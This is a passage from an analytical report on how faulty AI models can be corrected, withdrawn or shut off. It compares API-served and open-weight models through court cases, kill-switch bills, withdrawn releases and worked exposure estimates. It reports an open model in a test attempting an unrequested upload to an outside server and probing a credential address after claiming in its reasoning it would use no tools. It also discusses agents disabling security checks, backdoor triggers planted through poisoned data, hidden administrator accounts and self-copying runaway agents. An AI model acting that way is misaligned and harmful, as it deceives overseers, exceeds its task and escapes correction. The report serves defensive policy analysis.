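Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in Washington on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and considering instead the department's worry that the model is unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that there was a real prospect Anthropic would impose new limits on the military's use of Claude.

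In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. But in September the appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

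The courts reviewed separate decisions under different procurement laws, so the second ruling did not overturn the first. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November.

If Claude had a dangerous fault on these systems, the department would have to install a new model or remove the old one. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said removing Claude from Pentagon systems would likely take three months or more. It quoted Defense One as saying that operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models and check that replacements worked as expected. An administrator could presumably stop a single agent much sooner, though the work that depended on it would stop too.

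The judges' remaining worry, about unpredictability, is also relevant to correction. Even without remote access, Anthropic or any of its competitors can deliver a fault inside a new version, and the customer's tests may not include its trigger.

### The risks of central control

A provider can correct a model for all its users at once, but a faulty update can also reach them all. OpenAI's tests of the faulty GPT-4o update generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default could not suit them all.

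An update to a coding model could go wrong in the same way if it taught agents to switch off a security check whenever the check delayed a task. Engineers might at first be pleased that jobs were finishing sooner. If the provider released the update to 1% of its 400 customers for the first two days, only four would be exposed, but this would protect the other 396 only if somebody was measuring whether agents switched off the check. OpenAI's small trial missed the problem because users' approval was part of the problem.

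A setting that a provider applies to all customers can also work for most of them but not for one. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency, and nothing suggested that Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously.

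When a provider withdraws a model, all the services that depend on it can stop at the same time. The loss of Fable 5 left a reviewer at the technology site ServeTheHome with a development project "stopped in its tracks", and the reviewer found the older Opus models much less accurate for the task. A backup agent helps a company little if it and the main agent both run on the withdrawn model.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it for essential work. Withdrawing a model that had run hospital scheduling or a bank's payment checks for a year would probably do much more damage than the June shut-off did.

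Lost revenue and angry customers give a provider reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the Trump administration's requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei may well have been right, since the company judged the jailbreak to be minor. But a provider whose model had a serious fault would face the same pressure.

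The provider's interests can differ from everyone else's even when it is honest about the risk. Suppose a shut-off would cost the provider $20 million and its customers $5 million, while leaving the model on has a 10% chance of causing $300 million of damage. The expected damage is $30 million, which is more than the shut-off's total cost of $25 million, so shutting the model off is worthwhile. But if the provider would have to pay for only half of any damage, its own expected loss is $15 million, which is less than the $20 million it would lose by shutting the model off. Making the provider liable for more of the damage would bring its interests closer to everyone else's.

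Agreeing in advance on what counts as serious could also help. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they assist, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. For the most severe class, it promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also planned to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the proposal covers jailbreaks. A provider would need different criteria for a model that misbehaves without anyone asking it to.

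### Who may order a shut-off

A provider can withdraw a model on its own authority, subject to its contracts, and any customer, including a government agency, can stop using it. Procurement laws also let the Department of War exclude a supplier from its systems, including through contractors, but don't give it a general power to turn off a model for the public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the law at issue did not let the department bar Anthropic from other agencies or force all defence contractors to stop dealing with the company.

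The June directive went much further because it came from the Commerce Department under export control law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The order concerned foreign nationals, and it led to a worldwide shut-off only because Anthropic could not separate them from its other users. A provider that had verified every customer's nationality could have kept the model running for Americans, but it would have had to collect much more information about its users.

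The government had no settled procedure for such an order. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models for up to a month before release. Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in an article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset, but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it.

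Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, but complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also warned that applying the same standard to all leading developers would essentially halt new releases. The company had an obvious interest in a high standard for shut-offs, but a provider cannot check or repair a fault quickly if the government won't explain it.

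### The arguments over kill-switch laws

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill whose sponsors include the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, would require technology companies to build a shut-off mechanism into their AI systems. Its sponsors say they want this because "AI systems can go rogue". Another reason for a legal duty is that a company that profits from leaving a model on may be slow to turn it off, as in the example of the hesitant provider. A law could also require companies to rehearse a shut-off before they need one.

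Critics worry that a kill switch could itself cause a disaster, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. For example, an attacker, or an official acting on bad information, could use the switch on a model that power companies depend on. The article also describes the kind of scenario that inspires kill-switch bills, in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that relied on those passwords would not work.

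Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when using it would be justified. A company might lose an afternoon's work if one agent is stopped, while stopping every use of a model could affect hundreds of millions of people. An official who sees evidence of a fault in one skill might first order the provider to filter or reroute requests that rely on that skill, and to withdraw the whole model only if that failed.

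The Fable 5 case weakens the argument that API providers need a law to make them build a shutoff switch, because Anthropic already had one that worked within hours. The case also strengthens the argument for rules on using the switch, since the government eventually accepted a filter and rerouting for the requests that concerned it. Rules that required considering those measures first might have shortened the 19-day outage, if the filter could have been ready sooner.

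A shut-off could also work through hardware. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. The licence issuer could stop a model by stopping the chips it ran on. This method could work on downloaded weights as well as API-served models, but only on chips with the licensing mechanism. It would also give the issuer a way to control chips inside every organisation that used them.

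## What can be corrected after weights have been copied

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off or replace every copy. Tse and colleagues write that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop offering the weights, which would make the model harder to get, but existing copies would keep working.

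People who hold copies of the weights can still correct them. If the planted phrase made gpt-oss-120b open back doors, OpenAI could publish repaired weights, but the people holding copies would have to install them.

### How a correction spreads

| Step | Who must act | What they must know | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning or new weights | The developer | The fault, and which versions have it | Every existing copy, until its owner responds |
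| Remove or label the old file | Download sites | Which files have the fault, including re-uploads | Copies people already hold, and files under other names |
| Replace the model on rented services | Inference hosts | Which of their services run it | Copies on customers' own machines |
| Switch to the new weights | Organisations that run the model | That they have it, perhaps inside a product they bought | Forgotten servers and agents that nobody maintains |
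| Rebuild derivatives | The derivatives' makers | Which model they started from, and how they changed it | Abandoned derivatives, and other models built on them |

The developer first has to decide how much to reveal. If OpenAI published the phrase, every organisation could block it that day, but attackers could plant it in more code libraries and target anyone who had not yet blocked it. If OpenAI kept the phrase secret, organisations could neither filter it nor search their logs for it. An API provider can avoid this choice by blocking the phrase on its own machines before telling anyone. The developer of an open model can warn the largest hosts privately, but it doesn't know who most of the other holders of the weights are.

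Sometimes an outsider finds the fault and the developer stays silent. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a test that the Canadian AI company Cohere ran on an open-weight model from Alibaba. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere reran the task.

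Cohere published its findings on 26 October 2026, about two months after the model's release. By then the model had more than three million downloads, and people had made many compressed versions and coding derivatives of it. Alibaba had not commented by the next day. Cohere could warn users but could not replace the official file.

The evidence of a fault is limited. Cohere sells models to governments and benefits if they distrust Chinese ones. It published only one record of the behaviour, which ends before the result of the upload, and nobody had run the same test on other open models. The model may have learned the behaviour while training on Alibaba's test machines, and there is no evidence that anyone planted it. A user deciding whether to replace the model would therefore have had to act on a disputed warning, with no corrected version to switch to.

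Once a developer publishes new weights, a download site can delete the old file. This prevents some new installations but makes it harder for investigators to get the exact version they need to reproduce an incident. The site could avoid that problem by keeping the file behind a warning and giving access only to researchers. In either case, the site also has to find re-uploaded copies. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over when people upload derivatives of it, and a safety warning could be lost in the same way.

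Inference hosts can act faster than most organisations because they have staff who maintain the service. One host can correct the model for thousands of customers by switching them to a new version, but the switch can break their agents if that version behaves differently. A host might therefore offer both versions for a while, which would leave some customers on the faulty one.

An organisation that runs its own copy has more to do. An engineer at the online shop has to hear about the warning, find the servers that run the model, test the new weights with the shop's prompts and tools, and install them. If the model came as part of a product, the shop has to wait for the supplier. No one can make the shop install the update, and Tse and colleagues stress that corrections to open models work only if the people downstream choose to adopt them.

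Makers of derivatives may have the hardest job, because new base weights do not repair models already built from the old ones. Repeating a compression is fairly easy, but repeating a fine-tuning run takes the original training examples and computing power. The maker of a merged model may have to wait for corrections to several parent models. Someone who built on another derivative has to wait for that derivative to be corrected, or train the fault out directly. Some makers, such as a hobbyist who published a derivative two years ago, may do nothing.

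The law may not require anyone to rebuild a derivative. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Most people who compress or lightly fine-tune a model would probably not count as its provider. Tse and colleagues also say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes after release.

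### Withdrawn releases that stayed in circulation

Microsoft released an open model called WizardLM-2 in 2024 and deleted it a few hours later, because staff had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

Inference hosts had copies too. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says that Microsoft withdrew the model almost as soon as it launched. OctoAI kept it available and ran its own toxicity tests. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the base model, so a customer who later read a warning about WizardLM-2 might not have recognised the model. Another host, Novita AI, offers the withdrawn model on a page called *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*.

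Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missing test and had not announced a dangerous fault, so users had little reason to delete their copies. More users might have deleted them if Microsoft had warned of a back door.

Microsoft later removed the code for VibeVoice-TTS, a text-to-speech model, after finding people using it in ways it had not intended, according to a notice dated 5 September (Microsoft, 2025). The weights of the largest version survive in a copy that a user uploaded on 4 September, according to *vibevoice-models*, a Hugging Face page that redistributes them. The original licence allowed redistribution.

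The page also claims that Microsoft's safeguards are part of the weights and so remain in the copy. This is plausible for two of them, a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark. The third, logging users' requests, can't be part of the weights, because only the software running the model can keep a log. So Microsoft can't rely on logging to detect misuse of copies on other people's machines.

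Google did not withdraw Gemma's weights in 2025, though its removal of the model is sometimes cited as another example. After US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a defamatory accusation against her, Google responded by removing it from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* quotes Google as saying that it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool. Android Authority reported that developers could still use it through an API.

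Senator Blackburn objected that removing Gemma from one website did nothing about the copies developers had already built into their products. She complains in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that the model "has not been contained". She was a party to the dispute, but her description of the copies is right. She also wrote in her letter to Google that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure is probably the number of downloads.

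The WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice cases show that copies can outlast a withdrawal even when the developer acts within hours, but not how many people kept using the models.

### How long uncorrected copies last

A simple curve describes how a correction might spread after its publication:

uncorrected share after *t* days = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *f* is the share of copies that nobody ever corrects, and *h* is the half-life of the rest, meaning the number of days it takes to correct half of them. If *f* is 20% and *h* is 30 days, 60% of copies still have the fault after 30 days and 30% after 90 days. After a year the share with the fault is very close to 20%, and it stays there.

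The curve probably differs between kinds of copy. In the table, whose inputs are all invented, half of all copies run at inference hosts, 30% are original weights on organisations' own machines, and 20% are derivatives.

| Copies | *f* | *h* | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At inference hosts | 2% | 7 days | 51% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| On organisations' own machines | 20% | 30 days | 88% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
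| Derivatives | 50% | 90 days | 97% | 90% | 75% | 53% |
| All copies | | | 71% | 39% | 25% | 18% |

With these numbers, derivatives are a fifth of all copies at the start but 60% of the uncorrected ones after a year. If hosts acted faster, with a half-life of one day, the share of all copies still uncorrected after a week would fall from 71% to 47%, but the share after a year would still be 18%. Reducing the long-term share requires finding the copies that nobody maintains.

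The curve leaves out new faulty copies. Someone might download an old compressed version from a re-upload six months after the warning, so the uncorrected share could stop falling or rise. The curve also counts every copy equally, although an abandoned copy on a hobbyist's laptop matters much less than one with administrator rights at a bank.

Download counts are a poor guide to *f* and *h*, because downloading a new version does not delete the old one. To estimate them, researchers would have to follow the same installations over time. Repeated scans of exposed Ollama servers could do this if they recorded the exact version of each model, though they would miss servers behind firewalls. The turnover among leading open models on OpenRouter suggests that hosts' customers can switch within months. But they may have switched for a better or cheaper model, and people who switch for that reason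 may leave an old agent running.

An open model inside a purchased product poses the same problem as Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging program that developers had built into a vast number of Java applications. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The maintainers quickly published a fix, but many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j and had to wait for suppliers to update them.

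A faulty model would in some ways be harder to correct than Log4j. An updated Log4j does much the same job as the old one, but a retrained model may behave differently on tasks unrelated to the fault, so its users have more to test. Security tools can recognise a vulnerable copy of Log4j from its files, but comparing file hashes will not reveal that a fine-tuned or compressed model has inherited its parent's fault, because its weights are different. Log4Shell also drew worldwide attention because strangers could exploit it over the internet, whereas a rare fault in a coding agent might seem less urgent.

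Other differences would make correction easier. A company that rents models through a gateway can sometimes switch models by changing one line in its settings, and a company that installed a model on purpose at least knows it is there. Log4Shell's patching rate would therefore be only a rough guide to *h*. The comparison is a better guide to *f*, because some old copies probably persist whenever many separate owners have to install a fix.

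### What an organisation can do with its own copy

An organisation that runs its own weights doesn't have to wait for any of this. If the shop's engineers hear about the planted phrase at noon, they can stop the agent by five past. They can then filter the phrase, return to an earlier version or retrain the model without the developer's agreement. An API customer can stop its agent just as quickly and may be able to filter what it sends, but it can't repair the weights.

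Some local protections work even when the cause of a fault is unknown. In response to the Qwen case, Cornelißen recommends blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default and allowing only the addresses it needs for its task. This rule would block the upload whether Alibaba planted the behaviour or the model picked it up by accident. It would also protect a company whose agent runs on an API model, as long as the API provider's address was allowed.

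Cornelißen also recommends blocking 169.254.169.254, the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere gave the Qwen model the beginning of a command and let it write the rest, 23% to 36% of the completions contained this address. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere took this as an attempt to steal credentials. The percentages are weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because Cohere had already supplied part of a network command. But most agents don't need the address, so blocking it causes little disruption.

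Just before the upload attempt, the model had stated in its written reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere found the behaviour because it logged the commands the model issued, including the blocked ones. An organisation that monitors only an agent's reasoning could miss such an attempt.

Retraining a local copy takes more skill. The shop could train the model on many code files containing the phrase, each paired with a safe response, and then test whether the back-door command had disappeared. It would also have to check for new problems. Özcan and colleagues warn that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes, and that standard tests often miss this. A mistake in the shop's repair would affect only the shop.

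A local copy also keeps working when a provider fails or withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This can help during a security incident. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, identifies the model as Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues list incident response among the benefits of open weights because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines instead of depending on a few closed providers. Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.AI, helped write their framework and has an interest in this argument, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

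Finally, nobody outside the organisation can change its copy without breaking into its systems. A bank that has tested a model for six months can be sure it is running the weights it approved. This protects the bank from a bad update, but a fault the tests missed will also remain until someone at the bank acts. Local control is therefore most useful to organisations that have staff to read warnings, keep logs and test replacements. The owners of many exposed Ollama servers had not set a password, so they are unlikely to do any of this.

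### Reducing the need for a recall

Because developers can't recall open weights, they have more reason to look for faults before publishing them. In a staged release, a developer first gives a few outside testers access, then offers the model more widely through an API, and publishes the weights last. Until then, it can still correct or withdraw the model for everyone.

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in stages because of its potential for misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. API access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's own account, and it does not include what the testers found or whether the company changed the model as a result. Interest in such precautions is growing as open models improve. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model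 sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported in August that Z.AI was about to publish an open model that it said rivalled leading Western models in cybersecurity.

A staged release needs enough calls to reveal a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 100,000 calls, there is a 95% chance that it will occur at least once in about 300,000 calls. An API stage with many customers could reach that number quickly, while a handful of testers might not. Even more calls may be needed, because somebody has to notice the fault when it occurs. A fault that needs a secret trigger may not appear even in a billion calls.

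Competition can weaken staged release. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in tiers, as evidence accumulates that they can manage the risks. But they point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A developer that tests for three months might lose users to a rival that tests for a week, and those users would then all be exposed to any faults the rival missed.

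Developers can also filter the training data so that a model never learns something dangerous. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that tested this approach. Tse and colleagues cite it among several studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models given safeguards after training, without losing unrelated abilities. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

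These results concern what a model knows, but a shared fault is usually a tendency in how it behaves. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to refuse harmful requests. It is therefore doubtful that filtering would prevent an agent from bypassing security checks. Filtering out knowledge of hacking could limit the damage a misbehaving agent does, but the same knowledge helps agents defend systems, and Casper and colleagues regard separating the harmful uses from the defensive ones as an open problem.

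Filtering would also have trouble catching a planted trigger. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as few as 250 malicious training documents were enough to create one. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so a filter could remove almost every malicious document and still leave enough for the trigger to work.

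Tamper-resistance training aims to make a model's safeguards survive later fine-tuning, but results so far are weak. One approach, unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, and Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough.

Better tamper resistance would mainly protect against users who want to remove a safeguard, and would do little about a fault the developer had failed to notice. It could also hinder repairs if it made the model's behaviour harder to change in general, because the shop's engineers would have to retrain the same weights the developer had made resistant. A method that protected only selected safeguards would avoid this problem.

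Another idea is to encrypt the weights so that a model runs only after an authorised party supplies a key. Tse and colleagues describe this work as promising but say that nobody has yet demonstrated it on a frontier model. Whoever supplied the keys could stop every copy that depended on them, which would give open-weight models a control channel like an API provider's. Users would then lose their protection against outside interference, and many might prefer an unencrypted model.

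### Hosts, download sites and export controls

If a serious fault is found after release, Tse and colleagues say that the response has to shift from the developer to everyone else who distributes or runs the model. Large inference hosts are the most useful place to start, because each can correct the model for many customers at once. In the invented example, the share of uncorrected copies falls by 61 percentage points in the first month, and hosts account for about 46 of those points. A government or an industry group could help by keeping a list of hosts to warn privately, with an emergency contact at each.

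Download sites can slow the spread of new copies, but they can do less about copies already in use. Hugging Face, for example, could put a warning on a faulty model and on every derivative that names it as a base. It could also email people who downloaded the model while logged in, if it kept records of those downloads. Derivatives that do not name their base would not carry the warning unless someone traced them. Someone who was determined to keep a copy available could still move it to another site, as happened with WizardLM-2.

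Export controls are most effective before publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A government can order a company under its jurisdiction not to publish a model. After publication, people in dozens of countries may hold copies, and an order to the developer will not delete them.

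US controls on American developers would also miss many of the models in use. Stan reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, and Menlo Ventures found that Moonshot's Kimi models alone receive most of what US businesses spend on open models. The US government can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. It has more power over American hosts and cloud companies and could order them to stop serving a faulty model, much as it cut off access to Fable 5 through Anthropic. Businesses that run Kimi on their own machines would be unaffected unless a separate law covered them.

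A badly designed control could also delay a repair. If an American developer needed a licence to publish any powerful model's weights, it might have to wait for permission to release a corrected version while people continued to use the faulty one. An exemption for corrections would help, though officials would need a quick way to check that a new version repaired the fault without adding dangerous abilities.

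## Comparing the damage from one shared fault

Two measures help to compare a fault that reaches many organisations but disappears within a month with one that reaches a few and lasts for years. Peak exposure is the largest number of organisations that have the fault at the same time. Cumulative exposure also counts how long they have it. One organisation running the faulty model for one day adds one organisation-day, and the count runs until no organisation has the fault or a stated horizon is reached. Both measures use the privilege weights from the block-size formula, so an agent with a weight of 0.1 adds a tenth of an organisation-day each day.

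### The example worked through

In the invented example, the API block contains 380 organisations. Suppose the provider takes 20 days to notice the fault, three days to build and test a correction, and one day to deploy it. The cumulative exposure is 380 × 24 = 9,120 organisation-days.

The largest open-weight block contains 90 organisations. Nobody holds all their records, so noticing the fault takes 40 days, and preparing new weights takes another ten. That adds 90 × 50 = 4,500 organisation-days before the correction is available. It then spreads along the correction curve, with *f* = 20% of organisations never installing it and a half-life, *h*, of 60 days for the rest. Adding up the curve over *T* days gives the average time an organisation stays exposed after publication:

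average days = *fT* + (1 − *f*) × (*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*))

Over 365 days this comes to 73 + 68.2, or about 141 days. For 90 organisations, that is another 12,700 organisation-days.

| | API-served model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Peak exposure (organisations) | 380 | 90 |
| Organisation-days before the correction is available | 8,740 | 4,500 |
| Organisation-days while it spreads | 380 | 12,700 |
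| Cumulative exposure (organisation-days) | 9,120 | 17,200 |
| Organisations exposed a year after publication | 0 | 19 |

The peak is more than four times as high in the API case, but the total is nearly twice as high in the open case, at 12,700 organisation-days. Just over half of that total comes from the 18 organisations that never install the correction.

### Which inputs reverse the result

| Change to the example | API peak | Open peak | API organisation-days | Open organisation-days |
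|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 90 | 9,120 | 17,200 |
| The API provider takes 54 days to notice | 380 | 90 | 22,000 | 17,200 |
| Every open copy is eventually corrected | 380 | 90 | 9,120 | 12,200 |
| The same, with a half-life of 30 days | 380 | 90 | 9,120 | 8,400 |
| The count stops 60 days after the open correction is published | 380 | 90 | 9,120 | 8,700 |
| Open-weight agents hold five times as much privilege | 380 | 450 | 9,120 | 86,100 |
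| API customers divide evenly among five snapshots, and only one has the fault | 76 | 90 | 1,800 | 17,200 |

The total damage from the API-served model depends mostly on how soon the provider notices the fault. It exceeds the total from the open-weight model if noticing takes more than about 41 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, though that agent was not working for a customer.

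For open weights, copies that are never corrected matter more than copies that are corrected late. If 80% of the organisations installed the correction on the day it came out and the rest never did, the total would still be about 11,100. It would fall below the API figure only if somebody reached the owners who ignore warnings.

Some API customers can also keep a fault long after others are rid of it. If 150 of the 400 customers had pinned their agents to the faulty snapshot, and no filter covered them, about 142 would keep the fault. If those customers took another 57 days on average to move off the snapshot, the API total would match the open-weight total.

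How long to keep counting the damage is a matter of judgement. A short period makes the open case look better, because it leaves out most of the delay at organisations that are slow to fix the fault. Over two years, the open case's total reaches about 23,900 organisation-days. Whether the extra time matters depends on what the agents that still have the fault can do.

Correction speed does not affect the peak damage, because the peak comes before anyone has corrected anything. Only the sizes of the blocks can reverse the comparison of peaks.

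### Slow damage and sudden triggers

How much harm an organisation-day represents depends on the fault. Suppose a faulty agent has a fixed chance each day, *r*, of doing serious and irreversible harm to its organisation. After *d* days, the chance that it has done so is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*d*. The table applies this formula to the original example, allowing for open-weight users installing the correction on different dates.

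| Daily chance of serious harm | API organisations harmed | Open-weight organisations harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 15 |
| 0.66% | 56 | 56 |
| 10% | 350 | 90 |

When the daily chance of harm is low, the number of organisations harmed depends on cumulative exposure, and the open-weight case is worse. When the chance is high, nearly every organisation is harmed before a correction arrives, so the number depends on peak exposure.

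The API-served model therefore does better when a fault does its damage slowly and is found early. The shop's coding agent might, for example, occasionally leave out a check on who may read a customer's records. If somebody notices the fault on the second day with both models, the API total falls to 2,280 organisation-days. The open-weight total falls only to about 13,800, because noticing the fault sooner does not make people install the new weights faster.

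When a trigger acts everywhere at once, the model with the smaller block does less harm. If someone plants the phrase in a software update that every agent reads within an hour, the API provider's one-day rollout comes too late for all 380 organisations and can only prevent a second wave. The open-weight model does less harm, with 90 organisations affected, unless its agents hold so much more privilege that its block is the larger one.

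Even then, an attack may not compromise the whole block. Bruce Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, notes that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. An agent's surroundings can protect it in the same way, for example by blocking outgoing connections, but only if someone set this up beforehand. The survival rates in the example should account for these differences, and 95% may be too high for an attack that needs the agent to contact an outside server.

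Agents can also fail in large numbers without anyone planting a phrase. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) notes that refusals were rare among the hundreds of agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, though those agents were also exchanging messages.

### A compromised, unwilling or unaware provider

The API figures assume that the provider notices the fault and wants to remove it. If the provider is unaware of it, each extra day adds 380 organisation-days, compared with 90 for the open block.

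If the provider won't act, its customers have to protect themselves. Suppose they learn of the fault on day 20 and stop using the model at the same rate as open-weight users install a correction. The API total then rises to about 61,300 organisation-days, more than three times the open figure. Customers might leave faster, because revoking a key is easier than testing new weights, but some would stay because their work depends on the model.

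A developer who is unwilling to fix a fault has less power to delay the repair if the model's weights are open. Anyone who can find the fault and has the skill to retrain the model can publish a repaired version, though users still have to trust a stranger's work and install it.

A compromised provider is worse. In the earlier example, an attacker could send commands to all 1,000 of the provider's customers, including the 600 that use a sound model. Other shared systems carry the same risk. Fred Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to standardise its desktop computers. It warns against hastily consolidating servers, because an attacker who broke into their shared software layer would control all of them.

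Open weights on an organisation's own machines do better in all three versions of this situation, but those on rented machines can fail in the same way if an attacker takes over the inference host.

### Copies and accounts outside the original deployment

The incident may continue after the last organisation corrects its model. If the agent in the example has a 0.1% chance each day of creating a hidden administrator account, nine API customers and 15 open-weight users would have such an account. Each organisation would still have to find and disable the account after correcting its model, though an API provider might be able to tell from its records which customers should look.

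The arrangements differ more when the agent has set up copies of itself. An agent built on a served model can copy its program, instructions and keys to another machine, but the copy still has to send requests to the provider. The provider can refuse the requests if it recognises them, and if it withdraws the model, every copy loses access. An agent built on open weights can download the weights again and run them on any rented machine with enough memory. Its developer cannot stop it, so the people pursuing it must find the machine or persuade the company renting it out to shut it down.

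The API-served model therefore carries less risk from runaway copies, with two exceptions. First, a copied agent program could switch from the served model to a downloaded one and keep using the stolen credentials. Second, if the agent reached the provider's systems and copied the weights out, the provider could not recall them, just as the developer of an open model cannot, and might not know that copies existed.

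### The case against monoculture and the reply to it

Spreading organisations across several models seems like an obvious way to reduce the peak. Researchers have debated a similar proposal for hiring and lending, where many firms may come to rely on the same algorithm. They call this algorithmic monoculture.

A common objection to monoculture is that everyone fails together when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without such a change. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own method or with a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the runner-up from the same imperfect ranking. If both use their own methods, the second firm takes the top remaining candidate from an independent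 ranking, which may correct a mistake in the first firm's.

A small invented case shows the effect. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. With a private method, a ranking becomes half as likely for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, and the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. With the algorithm, the multiplier is 0.46 instead of 0.5, and the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. Each firm makes a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two hires are worth slightly less in total when both firms use the algorithm (2.472) than when both use private methods (2.483).

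*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture against several objections. One is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate whom the first firm rejects can still get the next job, because the first firm's choice is no longer available.

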